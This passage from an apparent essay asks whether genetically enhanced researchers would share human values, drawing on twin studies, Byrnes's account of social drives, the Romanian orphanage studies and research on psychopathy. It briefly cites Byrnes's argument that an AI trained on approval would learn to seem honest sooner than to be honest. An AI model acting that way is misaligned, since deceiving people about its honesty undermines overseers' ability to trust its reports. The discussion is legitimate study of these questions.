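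One of the book's animal examples is more troubling for supporters of enhancement. A Russian scientist bred tame foxes from wild ones in only 40 years. That is far too short for a new brain system to evolve, so the tame foxes presumably have much the same brain parts as their wild relatives, yet they seek people out instead of running away. Their coats also grew lighter, their skulls grew rounder, and some had floppy ears, so selecting hard for one trait can change others that nobody selected for.

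The foxes show how far selection can shift what an animal wants without giving it new motivational machinery. But breeders selected them for their behavior toward people, whereas enhancement would select humans for intelligence, so the comparison doesn't show that enhanced people would feel differently about others.

### How much ordinary people differ

Researchers usually estimate the heritability of personality by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, so any extra similarity between identical twins suggests a genetic influence. If scores on a trait correlate at 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins, the usual estimate of heritability is twice the difference, or 40%. The method assumes that parents and friends don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways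 that affect the trait.

*Heritability of Personality* (Vukasović and Bratko, 2015) combined results from more than 100,000 people and found an average heritability of 40%. Twin studies gave 47%, while studies of adoptees and other relatives gave only 22%. Part of the gap may come from genes that affect personality only in particular combinations, because identical twins share all of these combinations and other relatives share few of them. Part may also come from twin studies overestimating heritability.

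Attitudes are heritable too. In *Genetic Influences on Political Ideologies*, Hatemi and colleagues (2014) pooled over 12,000 pairs of twins from five democracies and found genetic influence on almost every measure of ideology they used. Earlier twin studies had attributed between 30% and 60% of the variation in social and political attitudes to genes. Arslan and Penke point out in *Evolutionary Genetics* that behavior geneticists have found genetic variation behind virtually every psychological difference they have examined.

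Opposition to the death penalty can be heritable without a gene specifically for that view. A person who frightens easily may want harsher sentences than a neighbor who doesn't, although both have the same machinery for fear. Heritable attitudes are therefore compatible with a shared design, but they also show that a shared design guarantees little agreement.

### Identical parts, different wants

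One of Yudkowsky's commenters argued that everyone may have the capacity for pity, but the amount varies from a great deal to almost none, so we can't predict from its universality how much a particular person will feel. Two sisters might both enjoy company, admiration and getting their own way, but one dreads hurting people and cares little about admiration, while the other badly needs admiration and soon gets over having hurt someone. Most people would want only the first sister in charge of a superintelligence, even though an anatomist might find no difference in the design of their brains.

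The shared design does rule out some goals. Neither sister would want to fill the galaxy with paperclips for their own sake. The recombination argument therefore gives much stronger reason to expect human concerns than good character, because a considerate person and a callous one may differ only in degree.

Even a person whose settings stayed the same might behave differently after enhancement. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that everyone may have inherited a rule such as "be aggressive when aggression is likely to work". Strong people would then be more aggressive than weak people, even though both had the same rule. They call this "reactive heritability", because aggression would run in families only as a reaction to strength, which is itself heritable. Intelligence could have a similar effect. If an enhanced person can outargue everybody she meets, manipulation will work for her more often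 than it used to. If she has also inherited a similar rule about manipulation, she may do more of it without any change in her drives.

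## How do inborn drives and upbringing produce a person's values?

A newborn has no view about lying, because she doesn't yet know that other people have beliefs. For drives she shares with everyone else to make her honest, something has to connect them to ideas she won't learn for years. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain in the hope of giving future AI systems something like human kindness, has proposed in detail how this could happen. He described the proposed brain circuits in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and their everyday effects in two later essays, *Social drives 1* and *Social drives 2*.

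### How a drive could reach an idea

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The cortex and a few other areas start life knowing nothing about the world and learn from experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the "Steering Subsystem", contain circuits that the genome specifies in detail, including the innate drives. These circuits send a reward signal when a hungry child eats and a punishment signal when she burns her hand. She learns to want whatever tends to happen just before a reward.

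Genes can't single out anything the cortex has learned. A child's idea of honesty is a pattern of connections that formed during her own life. Nothing marks that pattern as honesty, and her brother's is different, so genes can't simply make honesty rewarding. They can build crude detectors for faces, voices or scuttling movements, and attach reactions to those.

Learning then extends what the detectors respond to. A spider crossing the floor triggers an inborn alarm, and other parts of the child's brain learn to predict the alarm from whatever she was thinking about at the time. The prediction can then trigger the alarm without a spider in sight, so she feels uneasy when someone tells her there is a spider behind her, and shutting her eyes doesn't help. In the same way, she can react to her father when she is only thinking about him.

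To care about her father's feelings, she also needs to detect them, and Byrnes guesses at how she does this. Her brain has already learned which of her thoughts go with her own pleasure or distress. He suggests that when she notices another person, inborn circuits cut off her attention to her own body for a fraction of a second, so any idea of a feeling active at that moment is probably about the other person. If she has just looked at her crying brother, the active idea is distress, and the Steering Subsystem can register that someone else is unhappy.

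Her reaction depends on whether she sees him as a friend or an enemy. A friend's pleasure is rewarding and his distress is unpleasant, while the reverse is true for an enemy. Her reaction is stronger if the encounter seems important, which Byrnes links to a brief jump in bodily arousal. Whether he is thinking about her also matters, because if he is, she is detecting his feeling about *her*. Byrnes names the four resulting kinds of reward.

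| | The other person isn't thinking about her | The other person is thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: she wants them to be happy | Approval Reward: she wants them to think well of her |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: she wants them to suffer | Provocation Reward: she wants to pick a fight |

### One child learning honesty

Suppose a four-year-old breaks a lamp and blames her brother. She has learned by now that what she says affects what her parents believe, and the lie works. Her father scolds her brother, who cries. She is fond of him, so Sympathy Reward makes this unpleasant, and lying about him becomes a little less attractive. (So does staying in the room while he cries, which is one way that sympathy can fail.)

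Then her father finds out. He looks at her with disappointment, and this feels much worse, because he matters a great deal to her and she is the one who disappointed him. A week later she admits to spilling some paint, and he is pleased. Approval Reward has now given her a reason to tell the truth, but it would be just as good a reason to lie more skillfully. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that an AI system learning from approval would pick up "coming across as honest" more easily than honesty, and the same is presumably true of four-year-olds.

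By the age of seven, she can feel proud without her father in the room, because imagining his reaction immediately gives her a faint version of the same reward. Byrnes thinks people do this perhaps 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. When she admits something awkward and pictures how her father would feel if he knew, she is proud of herself. Her thoughts about herself are largely about how she looks to others, so they feel good when they match what the people she admires would admire. She comes to see honesty as what she really wants and the urge to lie as a temptation, although both desires are her own.

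At school she tells off a boy for copying homework, which helps her friends associate her with honesty. One reader of the essay doubted that Approval Reward could explain this. A child who had never seen anyone punish a cheat wouldn't expect credit for doing so, so the desire for approval couldn't start the practice of punishing cheats, though it could keep it going. Byrnes replied that ordinary anger could start it. People get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse, and everybody learns to treat anger as a sign of what a person cares about. After that, getting angry at cheats is a way to show others that one is honest.

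Suppose a thirteen-year-old girl cares much more about the opinions of seventeen-year-olds than those of her parents. If the older children admire speaking honestly, she will be prouder of doing it. If they admire deceiving teachers, she may become proud of that through the same mechanism. She may also feel no discomfort about lying to a girl she hates.

Byrnes describes a second route to honesty, which he thinks explains his own. A child who hates feeling confused will enjoy clear explanations and admire people who give them, and she may end up proud of being that sort of person. He says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. But this happens even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, and it hardly bothers him to annoy people by disagreeing openly if he is confident he is right. He concludes that he mostly fears failing by his own standards.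 He went back and forth for a long time on whether such pride would survive in someone whom nobody could catch.

### A hypothesis and its rival

Byrnes considers the division between learning and steering "rock-solid", but calls his specific social circuits "much more new and speculative". Nobody has found the cells that would mark another person as a friend or an enemy. Some evidence from rodents supports his proposal. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he notes that groups of cells in the hypothalamus can produce inborn social reactions. Rats will also release a trapped rat, but only if they are friendly toward it. He concedes that this could have a simpler explanation, such as that rats find a happy rat's squeak rewarding to hear.

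The broader claim that approval teaches children their community's norms doesn't depend on his circuits. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* defends it separately, arguing that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history.

Many evolutionary psychologists think that more of morality is inborn. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a theory on which everyone has a norm system, a set of psychological mechanisms for learning local rules, obeying them and punishing people who break them. The rules themselves differ between communities. On this theory, the girl with the lamp could feel that she shouldn't lie as soon as she understood there was a rule against it, whether or not she wanted anybody's approval.

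Some researchers go further and propose an inborn moral core. *Cultivating conscience* (2021) cites experiments in which babies watched one puppet help another and a third puppet hinder it. Three-month-olds looked longer at the helpful puppet, and six- and ten-month-olds reached for it. But attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results, and even babies this young may have learned to prefer helpers from being helped themselves.

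Both theories imply that an enhanced child would inherit a capacity to care about other people's reactions or rules, but would need to learn specific values from other people. The theories differ most if she thinks little of the people around her. If she has a norm system, she should still absorb her community's rules, much as she would absorb its accent. If Byrnes is right, she will take few values from people who seem unimportant to her and many from people she admires, so her character will depend more on who is around her.

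### When a good home isn't enough

Neurologists at the University of Iowa studied two young adults whose prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, had been damaged before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over one of them, a woman, when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but at three she barely responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family, lied chronically and attacked people, and she never expressed guilt. The other, a man, had lost part of his right frontal lobe in surgery for a tumor when he was three months old. He also lied often, sometimes for no apparent reason. Both came from stable middle-class homes with college-educated parents who spent a lot of time raising them, and their siblings were well adjusted.

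Both scored normally on intelligence tests, but they reasoned about moral dilemmas like ten-year-olds, mainly by asking how to avoid punishment. In a card game, they kept choosing decks that paid well at first but lost money in the long run. Unlike healthy players, they didn't begin to sweat slightly before picking a risky card, although they reacted normally to a sudden loud noise.

People who suffer similar damage as adults also make terrible decisions, but they can usually still explain the moral rules, and they seldom steal or attack anyone. They had decades to learn the rules before the injury, while the two Iowa patients may never have learned them. In a later experiment, people with early damage were more willing than others to break moral rules for their own benefit. One of them said it would be fine to lie on a résumé, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that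 the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*.

Two cases could be a coincidence, so Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex*, examined all seven patients in the Iowa registry whose prefrontal damage occurred between before birth and just over five years of age and who had no significant damage elsewhere. Two of them appear to be the original pair. Six had severe social impairments, and none of the three adults could live independently. Five of the six had broadly normal intelligence. The seventh patient, a nine-year-old girl, functioned fairly well, though she sometimes threatened or attacked her siblings. Seven other patients with childhood damage outside the frontal lobes didn't show the same pattern.

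The sample is tiny, and the psychologist who rated the patients' behavior knew the purpose of the study. The nine-year-old may also develop problems later, since the man with the tumor had only mild difficulties in his first years at school. The result is still striking, because young children often recover well from brain injuries, and even those who lose the whole left side of the cortex can end up with fairly good language. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (2011) suggests that early prefrontal damage may be worse than late damage because distant parts of the brain need this region to develop normally.

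These patients had good parents and adequate intelligence, and still didn't acquire ordinary moral conduct. Their damage was to the cortex, which Byrnes counts among the parts of the brain that learn, so their cases don't directly show what happens when someone lacks the inborn drives. They do suggest that someone can have those drives and a loving home and still not become a decent adult if the brain can't learn from them. Leaving the structures beneath the cortex alone therefore isn't quite enough to preserve human values in enhanced people. Common variants that add a fraction of an IQ point are a far smaller change than the loss of a frontal lobe, but genes that affect intelligence probably have much of their effect in the cortex.

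### When the home is missing

Researchers cannot ethically deprive children of an upbringing to test how much it matters, but the Romanian government did so on a large scale under Nicolae Ceaușescu. *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant* (2016) describes orphanages where children had bad food, poor hygiene and little or no personal care. After Ceaușescu's regime fell in 1989, British families adopted some of these children.

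The English and Romanian Adoptees study has followed 165 of these children since the mid-1990s, along with 52 children adopted within the UK before they were six months old. Most of the Romanian children had entered the institutions soon after birth. They had stayed for an average of 12.5 months, and for up to 43 months, according to *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (2026).

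By the age of six many of them had largely caught up, but a substantial minority had lasting problems with attention, thinking or relationships. Some had quasi-autism, a pattern resembling autism that followed deprivation. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* (2023) reports 26 such children, all among the 101 who had spent more than six months in an institution. Children who left earlier did about as well as the British adoptees.

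The evidence on moral character is weaker. *Emotional difficulties in early adolescence following severe early deprivation* (Colvert, Rutter and colleagues) found that the Romanian children's emotional difficulties had grown between the ages of 6 and 11 but their conduct problems hadn't. *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees* (Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter, 2012) examined callous-unemotional traits, which include indifference to other people's feelings, when the adoptees were about 15. The most callous fifth had not spent significantly longer in institutions than the rest (p = 0.08). By their parents' reports, 19 of the 22 most callous teenagers didn't have conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent serious misbehavior. But the researchers defined "most callous" by comparing the adoptees with each other, so this result can't show whether the group as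 a whole was more callous than other teenagers.

Children who left the orphanages early may also have differed from those who stayed. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by randomly assigning children in Romanian institutions to move to foster care or stay where they were. *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits Following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) found that at age 12, boys assigned to foster care had fewer callous-unemotional traits than boys assigned to stay. Because of the random assignment, this is the best evidence here that upbringing affects how much a child cares about other people, although the benefit was found in boys.

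Byrnes's account fits these results. A baby in an orphanage can detect faces and voices, but if no particular person is ever delighted or disappointed with her, she gets few of the experiences from which he thinks moral feeling grows. A norm system would also have little to learn from, so the studies don't favor either theory. They also can't separate the effects of too little affection from those of too little food.

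Children can still develop normal social behavior after a bad start if decent care begins within about six months. An enhanced child whose parents had gone to great trouble and expense to have her would almost certainly get that care. The unusual part of her upbringing would come later and from a different source.

### A child far more able than everyone around her

An enhanced child's early years would be nearly the same as anyone else's. She would be hungry and tired, fall over, want her mother, and be much smaller than the adults caring for her. Byrnes points out that human social drives have always operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed. All three conditions would hold for an enhanced child, while an AI system might meet none of them.

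More would change once she could outthink her family. At six she might tell lies her father couldn't detect. The four-year-old with the lamp learned partly from getting caught, and a child who is seldom caught gets fewer such lessons. She would also be quicker to find exceptions to her parents' rules. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025) stresses that people sometimes have to challenge moral rules as well as obey them, and that working out which rules a society needs is intellectually hard. If she can win every argument about honesty at eight, she may have understood something her parents missed, or she may just have become good at making excuses.

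She would probably also receive an unusual kind of attention. Byrnes thinks the same circuit produces both compassion and the wish for admiration, and that their balance depends on which situations trigger it. Someone whose circuit is triggered mostly when other people are looking at her will learn mainly to want their admiration. A child whom adults are always testing, praising and showing to visitors would get a lot of practice at wanting admiration, and perhaps less at noticing how people feel when they aren't thinking about her.

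She might also misjudge what other people want. Byrnes argues that we assume by default that others feel what we would feel in their place, and correct the assumption when it fails. He describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat a video game and beams afterward, although the adult has told him he doesn't care. Most children grow out of this as they learn about other people. The assumption is less reliable for someone whose mind is unlike her neighbors', though greater intelligence should help her correct it. If she didn't, she could be kind and still give people what she would want instead of what they want.

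If her classmates bored her and her teachers couldn't keep up with her, Byrnes's account predicts that she would care less about their approval. She would still have standards, because people can take pride in what a dead scientist, a religious figure or even a cartoon character would think of them. But her parents would have less influence over whom she admired.

It is uncertain how much any of this would matter. Byrnes thinks that differences in adult personality within one culture come more from the strength of innate drives than from childhood. He says people try out different ways of behaving and keep the ones that suit them. If he is right, an odd childhood would do limited harm to a girl with ordinary sympathy. But his view rests largely on heritability research, which has included very few families with a child whose IQ is 180.

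Psychologists have studied a few children who come close. In the first half of the twentieth century, Leta Hollingworth followed 12 children with IQs above 180. Many struggled to find friends, because children their own age couldn't follow the complicated games they invented and older children didn't want to play with someone so small. Hollingworth thought scores between about 125 and 155 were the easiest to live with. Miraca Gross later followed 60 Australian children with scores of 160 or more. Those who skipped several grades mostly made friends, while many who stayed with their age group were lonely.

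Both women studied children whose abilities had already attracted attention, so they may have missed happier or quieter prodigies. The scores came from an older method, which compared a child's mental age with her actual age and produced far more very high results than a bell curve would. A score of 180 on those tests is much more common than one person in 20 million. Loneliness is also poor evidence about character, since a lonely child may be honest and kind.

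Gross's results do suggest that much of the difficulty comes from a lack of suitable company. Enhanced children in a large group could provide that company for one another, since they would have friends who understood their jokes and could tell when they were lying. On Byrnes's account, they would also care most about one another's approval, and could come to take pride in things that nobody outside the group admired.

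## What does psychopathy show about sharing a human brain?

Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes little empathy or guilt, frequent lying and manipulation and, on most scales, antisocial conduct. A psychopath has human genes and a human brain, and may have grown up in an ordinary home with loving parents. He wants money, sex, excitement and admiration, as many people do, but hurting someone to get them hardly bothers him. He has human concerns without good character, which makes him the clearest counterexample to any argument that a shared brain alone leads to shared decency. The case for enhanced researchers can still hold if psychopaths are rare, if high intelligence doesn't make them more common, and if a project could keep most of them out.

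### Scoring a personality

The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley did more than anyone else to shape the modern idea of psychopathy. In 1941 he described people who seemed charming and sane but felt no remorse and could not love anyone. He thought some of them would never commit a crime.

The standard measure, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), came out of research on prisoners and gives crime more weight. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their official records, and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2. A total of 30 or more out of 40 usually counts as psychopathy. Eight items cover things like charm, lying and lack of empathy. Another ten cover impulsiveness, irresponsibility and crime, including juvenile delinquency.

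Under this scoring, somebody with full marks on the eight items about charm and coldness, and none on the others, would get 16, just over half the cut-off. Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, put everyone who scored 20 or less in their low-psychopathy group. At least one man in that group had 12 points on those eight items, about the average for the high-psychopathy group. A callous person with enough self-control to stay out of trouble can therefore get a low score, and an alignment project would have most reason to fear that sort of psychopath.

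Questionnaires avoid the emphasis on crime and are cheaper, but they rely on people to describe themselves honestly. Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on the measure used. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults, none drawn from prisons or clinics. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%.

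| Group or measure | Estimated prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other measures, mostly questionnaires | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |
| General community | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Staff and members of certain organizations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |

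Part of the spread comes from loose definitions. Two of the studies counted students as psychopathic if they endorsed at least 8 of 16 statements, a much lower threshold than 30 points on the PCL-R. The high figure for organizations comes from three samples totaling 668 people, including managers, purchasing professionals and advertising agency staff. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) applied six definitions to the same 682 people, and all six definitions gave low rates.

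The percentages also depend on the cutoff researchers choose. Sanz-García and colleagues think the evidence favors treating psychopathy as the far end of normal personality, with no natural break between psychopaths and everyone else. A man who scores 31 on the checklist differs only slightly from one who scores 28. The 1.2% figure is still a reasonable starting point for severe cases, but the true rate could easily be two or three times as high.

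### Callous children

Researchers who study the origins of psychopathy mostly measure callous-unemotional traits in children, since few young children have a criminal record. *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005) used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of twins. The researchers selected pairs in which at least one twin was in roughly the most callous tenth, then measured how much closer to the average the other twin scored. The difference was smaller for identical twins than for fraternal twins, which implied a heritability of 67%, according to *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*.

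Some of these children also behaved very badly. Among badly behaved children who weren't callous, genes and a shared home both made a moderate difference. Among those who were also callous, genes made a large difference, and the researchers detected no effect of growing up in the same home. *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) later analyzed mothers' ratings of 8,958 pairs between the ages of 7 and 16. It attributed 76.5% of the differences in children's starting levels of these traits to genes, but 43.6% of the differences in how those levels changed.

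Parents still matter to some extent. Among the five-year-old twins, growing up in the same home made children more alike. ACAMH's *Genetic and environmental influences on callous-unemotional traits vary with age* cites a study of identical twins in which differences in parenting predicted differences in callousness. Identical twins have the same genes, so genes can't explain that result, although a callous child may also provoke harsher treatment. In the Bucharest experiment, foster care made boys less callous. Twin studies include few children from orphanages, so they provide little evidence about the effects of extreme neglect.

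Most children, including many callous ones, never experience that kind of neglect. If parents contribute to a child's callousness mainly through their genes, a loving home will protect an enhanced child less than the parents might hope. Callousness would probably be about as common among enhanced children as among others, unless the enhancement itself made it more or less likely.

### The search for a missing part

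If psychopaths lacked some identifiable part of the brain, a defender of the argument could reply that they don't share our motivational machinery. A project could also scan its candidates and turn away anyone without that part. For years researchers thought they were close to finding such a part. Some traced psychopathy to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, because psychopathic people make some of the same mistakes on tests as patients with damage there. Others traced it to the amygdala, which is involved in fear, or to a wide network that includes both areas.

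The scans have not supported these theories well. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) collected 101 studies of the middle of the frontal lobes. Of 1,573 tests for a relationship with psychopathy, 85.4% found none, and the positive results were widely scattered. If there were no relationship, about 5% of tests should come out positive by chance. The excess over 5% could reflect a real difference, or researchers reporting whichever tests worked. Studies with more statistical power found a relationship slightly more often, which fits a real but modest difference.

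The review articles give a very different impression. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, counted 791 comparisons of brain structure in the original studies and found that 64% showed no difference. Only 9% of the results that 45 reviews cited from this literature were negative. Three of the four researchers also worked on the frontal-lobe review, so the two critiques aren't fully independent, but the counts are easy to check.

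Summaries of the evidence on the amygdala contradict each other. *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* reports increased activity there across studies, and *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* reports decreased activity. Studies of brain structure also disagree. Most earlier studies that found a difference found less gray matter in psychopaths, and *Source-based morphometry analyses yield associations between large-scale structural brain networks* describes widespread deficits in imprisoned adolescents with psychopathic traits. But Radecki and colleagues scanned 804 imprisoned men, a large sample for this field, and found that the highly psychopathic ones had a larger cortical surface. They could also use the scans to predict scores on the charm and coldness items for men they hadn't used to build their model. That is promising, but we are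 a long way from being able to use a scan to decide whether to hire somebody.

Psychopaths' brains must differ from other people's somehow, since their behavior does. The differences found so far look like ordinary variation in parts that everyone has, which is roughly what the recombination argument would predict. So we can't simply reply that psychopaths lack the shared design. A psychopath seems to have that design, but with very little of the usual concern for others.

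### Illness or strategy?

Psychiatrists have usually regarded psychopathy as a disorder. On one influential definition, a disorder is a harmful dysfunction, meaning that a mechanism fails to do what it evolved to do and the failure causes harm. Psychopathy is harmful, but some researchers doubt that it involves such a failure. A man who lies to women, cheats his partners and moves on before they find out may have many children, so frequency-dependent selection could keep such men in the population as long as they stayed rare.

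The psychologist Linda Mealey developed this idea in 1995. According to Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021) in *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*, she proposed an inherited form, which she called primary psychopathy, and a secondary form that certain circumstances bring out in people who could have behaved otherwise. They find little evidence for the secondary form. A bad home generally predicts bad behavior in young people, but callous young people tend to behave badly whatever their home is like.

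Several findings fit the idea that psychopathy is an inherited strategy. People who are more psychopathic tend to have more children, while people with serious mental disorders tend to have fewer. Psychopaths don't seem to have had more complications at birth than other people. In *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder*, Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2013) defend their earlier finding that psychopathy goes with less violence against genetic relatives, as we'd expect if evolution had shaped whom psychopaths exploit. Their critics had disputed this interpretation and argued that psychopathy often accompanies other disorders.

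Pullman and colleagues used handedness to test whether psychopathy is a disorder. Disturbances in early brain development make people somewhat more likely to be left-handed or to use both hands, so if such disturbances cause psychopathy, fewer psychopaths should be right-handed. Across 16 studies, psychopaths were as likely as other people to be right-handed. This is only weak evidence against the disorder theory, because handedness is a very indirect sign of what happened in the womb, and it does little to support any particular alternative. Among offenders, those who scored high on charm and coldness tended to be right-handed more often, and those who scored high on impulsive and antisocial behavior less often, so the term "psychopathy" may cover two different conditions.

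The strategy theory also does badly on Tooby and Cosmides's tests. Impulsiveness is a handicap for a swindler, so the traits don't fit together well as a strategy. Nobody can check the predicted share of cheats while estimates of the real share differ by a factor of four. And there is no natural break between psychopaths and other people to suggest a genetic switch with two settings. *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* offers a different version, in which natural selection favors occasional psychopathic *acts* among people who mostly cooperate, rather than a small class of psychopathic people.

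This dispute matters for enhancement because removing harmful mutations might make psychopathy rarer if they cause much of it. If psychopathy is a strategy, psychopaths may be as healthy as anyone else, and parents who chose their healthiest and cleverest embryos could still have a psychopathic child. The evidence doesn't settle which theory is right, though even defenders of the strategy theory accept that the most extreme cases are probably dysfunctional.

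### Are psychopaths cleverer than other people?

Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) found in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* that psychopaths were very slightly less intelligent than other people on average. Cleckley had thought they were more intelligent, and films have done a lot to spread that idea. Across 94 studies and 46,784 people, the correlation between intelligence and total psychopathy was −0.07. Impulsive and antisocial behavior accounted for most of this (−0.09). The correlation was 0.01 for the charm and coldness items taken together.

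That last figure may combine two opposite tendencies. When the researchers separated the items, more intelligent people scored a little higher on the interpersonal ones, such as charm and manipulation (0.14), and a little lower on emotional coldness (−0.16). The first result is shaky, because *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, which drew on 143 studies, found intelligence unrelated to the interpersonal traits. It also found correlations close to zero for narcissism and for Machiavellianism, a cold and calculating approach to other people. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, an earlier analysis of 48 samples by O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, also found no support for the idea of the "evil genius".

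The analysis of 143 studies included a pool of raw data from 966 people, in which the correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was −0.32. Each original sample may have covered too narrow a range of people to show this relationship. But pooling can also create a correlation when one sample happens to be both less intelligent and more psychopathic than another. The pooled data showed no sign that the relationship changes direction at higher levels of intelligence, but the average IQ was 93, so they provide little evidence about people with an IQ of 150.

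A correlation near zero means that high intelligence is little reason to suspect psychopathy and little protection against it. At −0.07, a person with an IQ of 150 (3.3 SDs above the mean) would be expected to score about 0.23 SDs below average on psychopathy. If psychopathy scores followed a bell curve with 1.2% of people above the cut-off, the rate at that IQ would fall to about 0.6%. If the correlation were 0.01, as it is for charm and coldness, the rate would hardly change. Between 20,000 and 40,000 of the roughly 3.5 million people with IQs of 150 or more would then be psychopaths. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has measured the rate among people that intelligent. It also applies to people who are naturally intelligent, and raising someone's intelligence might have different effects.

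A person can be both highly intelligent and highly psychopathic. Among the prisoners whom Radecki and colleagues studied, the high- and low-psychopathy groups had average IQs of 100 and 99, and the highest IQ in the study, 137, belonged to a man in the high-psychopathy group. The highly psychopathic men reported less sympathy for unfortunate people. They also said they were worse at seeing things from another person's point of view, but that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the difference in sympathy. These are self-reports from men with a tendency to lie. If they are accurate, such men understand other people about as well as other prisoners do but care about them less. Greater intelligence would presumably improve their understanding.

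### Screening a team of 100

Suppose a project hires 100 enhanced researchers at random from a population in which 1.2% are psychopaths. The chance that none of them is a psychopath is 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 30%, so the chance of hiring at least one is about 70%.

Now suppose the project has a test that catches 80% of psychopaths and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else. Both figures are invented, and no existing test is known to do this well with such people. Among 10,000 applicants, 120 are psychopaths, and 24 of them pass. Of the other 9,880, about 9,386 pass. Psychopaths make up about one in 390 of those who pass, and the chance of having at least one in a team of 100 falls to about 23%.

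To fill its 100 places, the project would turn away only about six people, one of whom, on average, would be a psychopath, so the test seems well worth using. A second test of the same quality would bring the 23% down to about 5% if the two tests' errors are unrelated. But if the same people can cheat on both, the second test adds very little.

The result also depends heavily on the starting rate. At 4.5%, an unscreened team of 100 would almost certainly include a psychopath, and the screened team would still have a 63% chance of including one. Applicants also wouldn't be a random sample of the population, because work that offers fame and influence over the world's most important technology might disproportionately attract people who badly want both.

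Faking is probably the most serious problem. Anyone can guess the right answer when a questionnaire asks whether they feel bad after hurting a friend. The PCL-R is harder to beat because the rater compares the interview with official records, so court papers may expose a man who falsely describes himself as a devoted father. But a young prodigy who has always been too clever to get caught will have a clean record, so enhancement would weaken the test most with the people it most needs to catch. If candidates like her reduce the share of psychopaths the test catches from 80% to 40%, the team's chance of including one rises from 23% to 53%.

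### A rare exception or a warning?

An optimist can fairly point out that about 99 people in 100 are not psychopaths by the strictest measure. Across billions of births, human genes and ordinary families have nearly always produced people with at least some concern for others, which is a better record than most technologies have. If the project's researchers check one another's work and none of them can do much alone, the project could probably tolerate one or two psychopaths, as hospitals and universities presumably do already.

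Pessimists reply that psychopathy removes the trait that people's trust depends on and leaves nearly everything else in place. A psychopath can be intelligent, ambitious, charming and healthy. Brain scans show no large or consistent defect, and the difference seems to be mostly inherited. In Byrnes's terms, a child who got very little reward from other people's happiness might still enjoy their approval, and could learn to act kind without becoming kind. If natural variation can cause this in about one person in 80, a project that made hundreds of genetic changes to raise IQ would need some evidence that it wasn't accidentally removing the same trait.

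Both sides are right about the facts, and which facts matter more depends on how much power any one researcher has. A 1% chance of callousness is acceptable in a colleague, but much less so in someone who could seize control of a superintelligence. People below the cut-off for psychopathy also pose risks, because callousness varies by degrees. A team of 100 ordinary people with no psychopaths would still include about nine from the most callous tenth of the population, and a test for psychopathy would let most of them through.

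## How far do moral values differ between cultures and over time?

Even if a project screened out every psychopath, it might hire two kind and honest researchers, one from Oslo and one from a Fijian village, who both want to do the right thing but disagree about what it is. If such disagreements are small, it doesn't much matter where enhanced researchers grow up, but if they are large, "values close to ours" means little unless we specify whose values count as "ours".

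### Seven kinds of behavior that people approve of

John Locke thought almost every moral principle was rejected by some society, whereas David Hume thought nature had given all humans the same moral feelings. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested these views in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* and sided with Hume. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Their theory predicts that every society will approve of seven things: helping family, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

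They searched an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies from every region of the world and found 3,460 relevant paragraphs. They then looked for any sign that people considered one of the seven behaviors good or bad. Of 962 such observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

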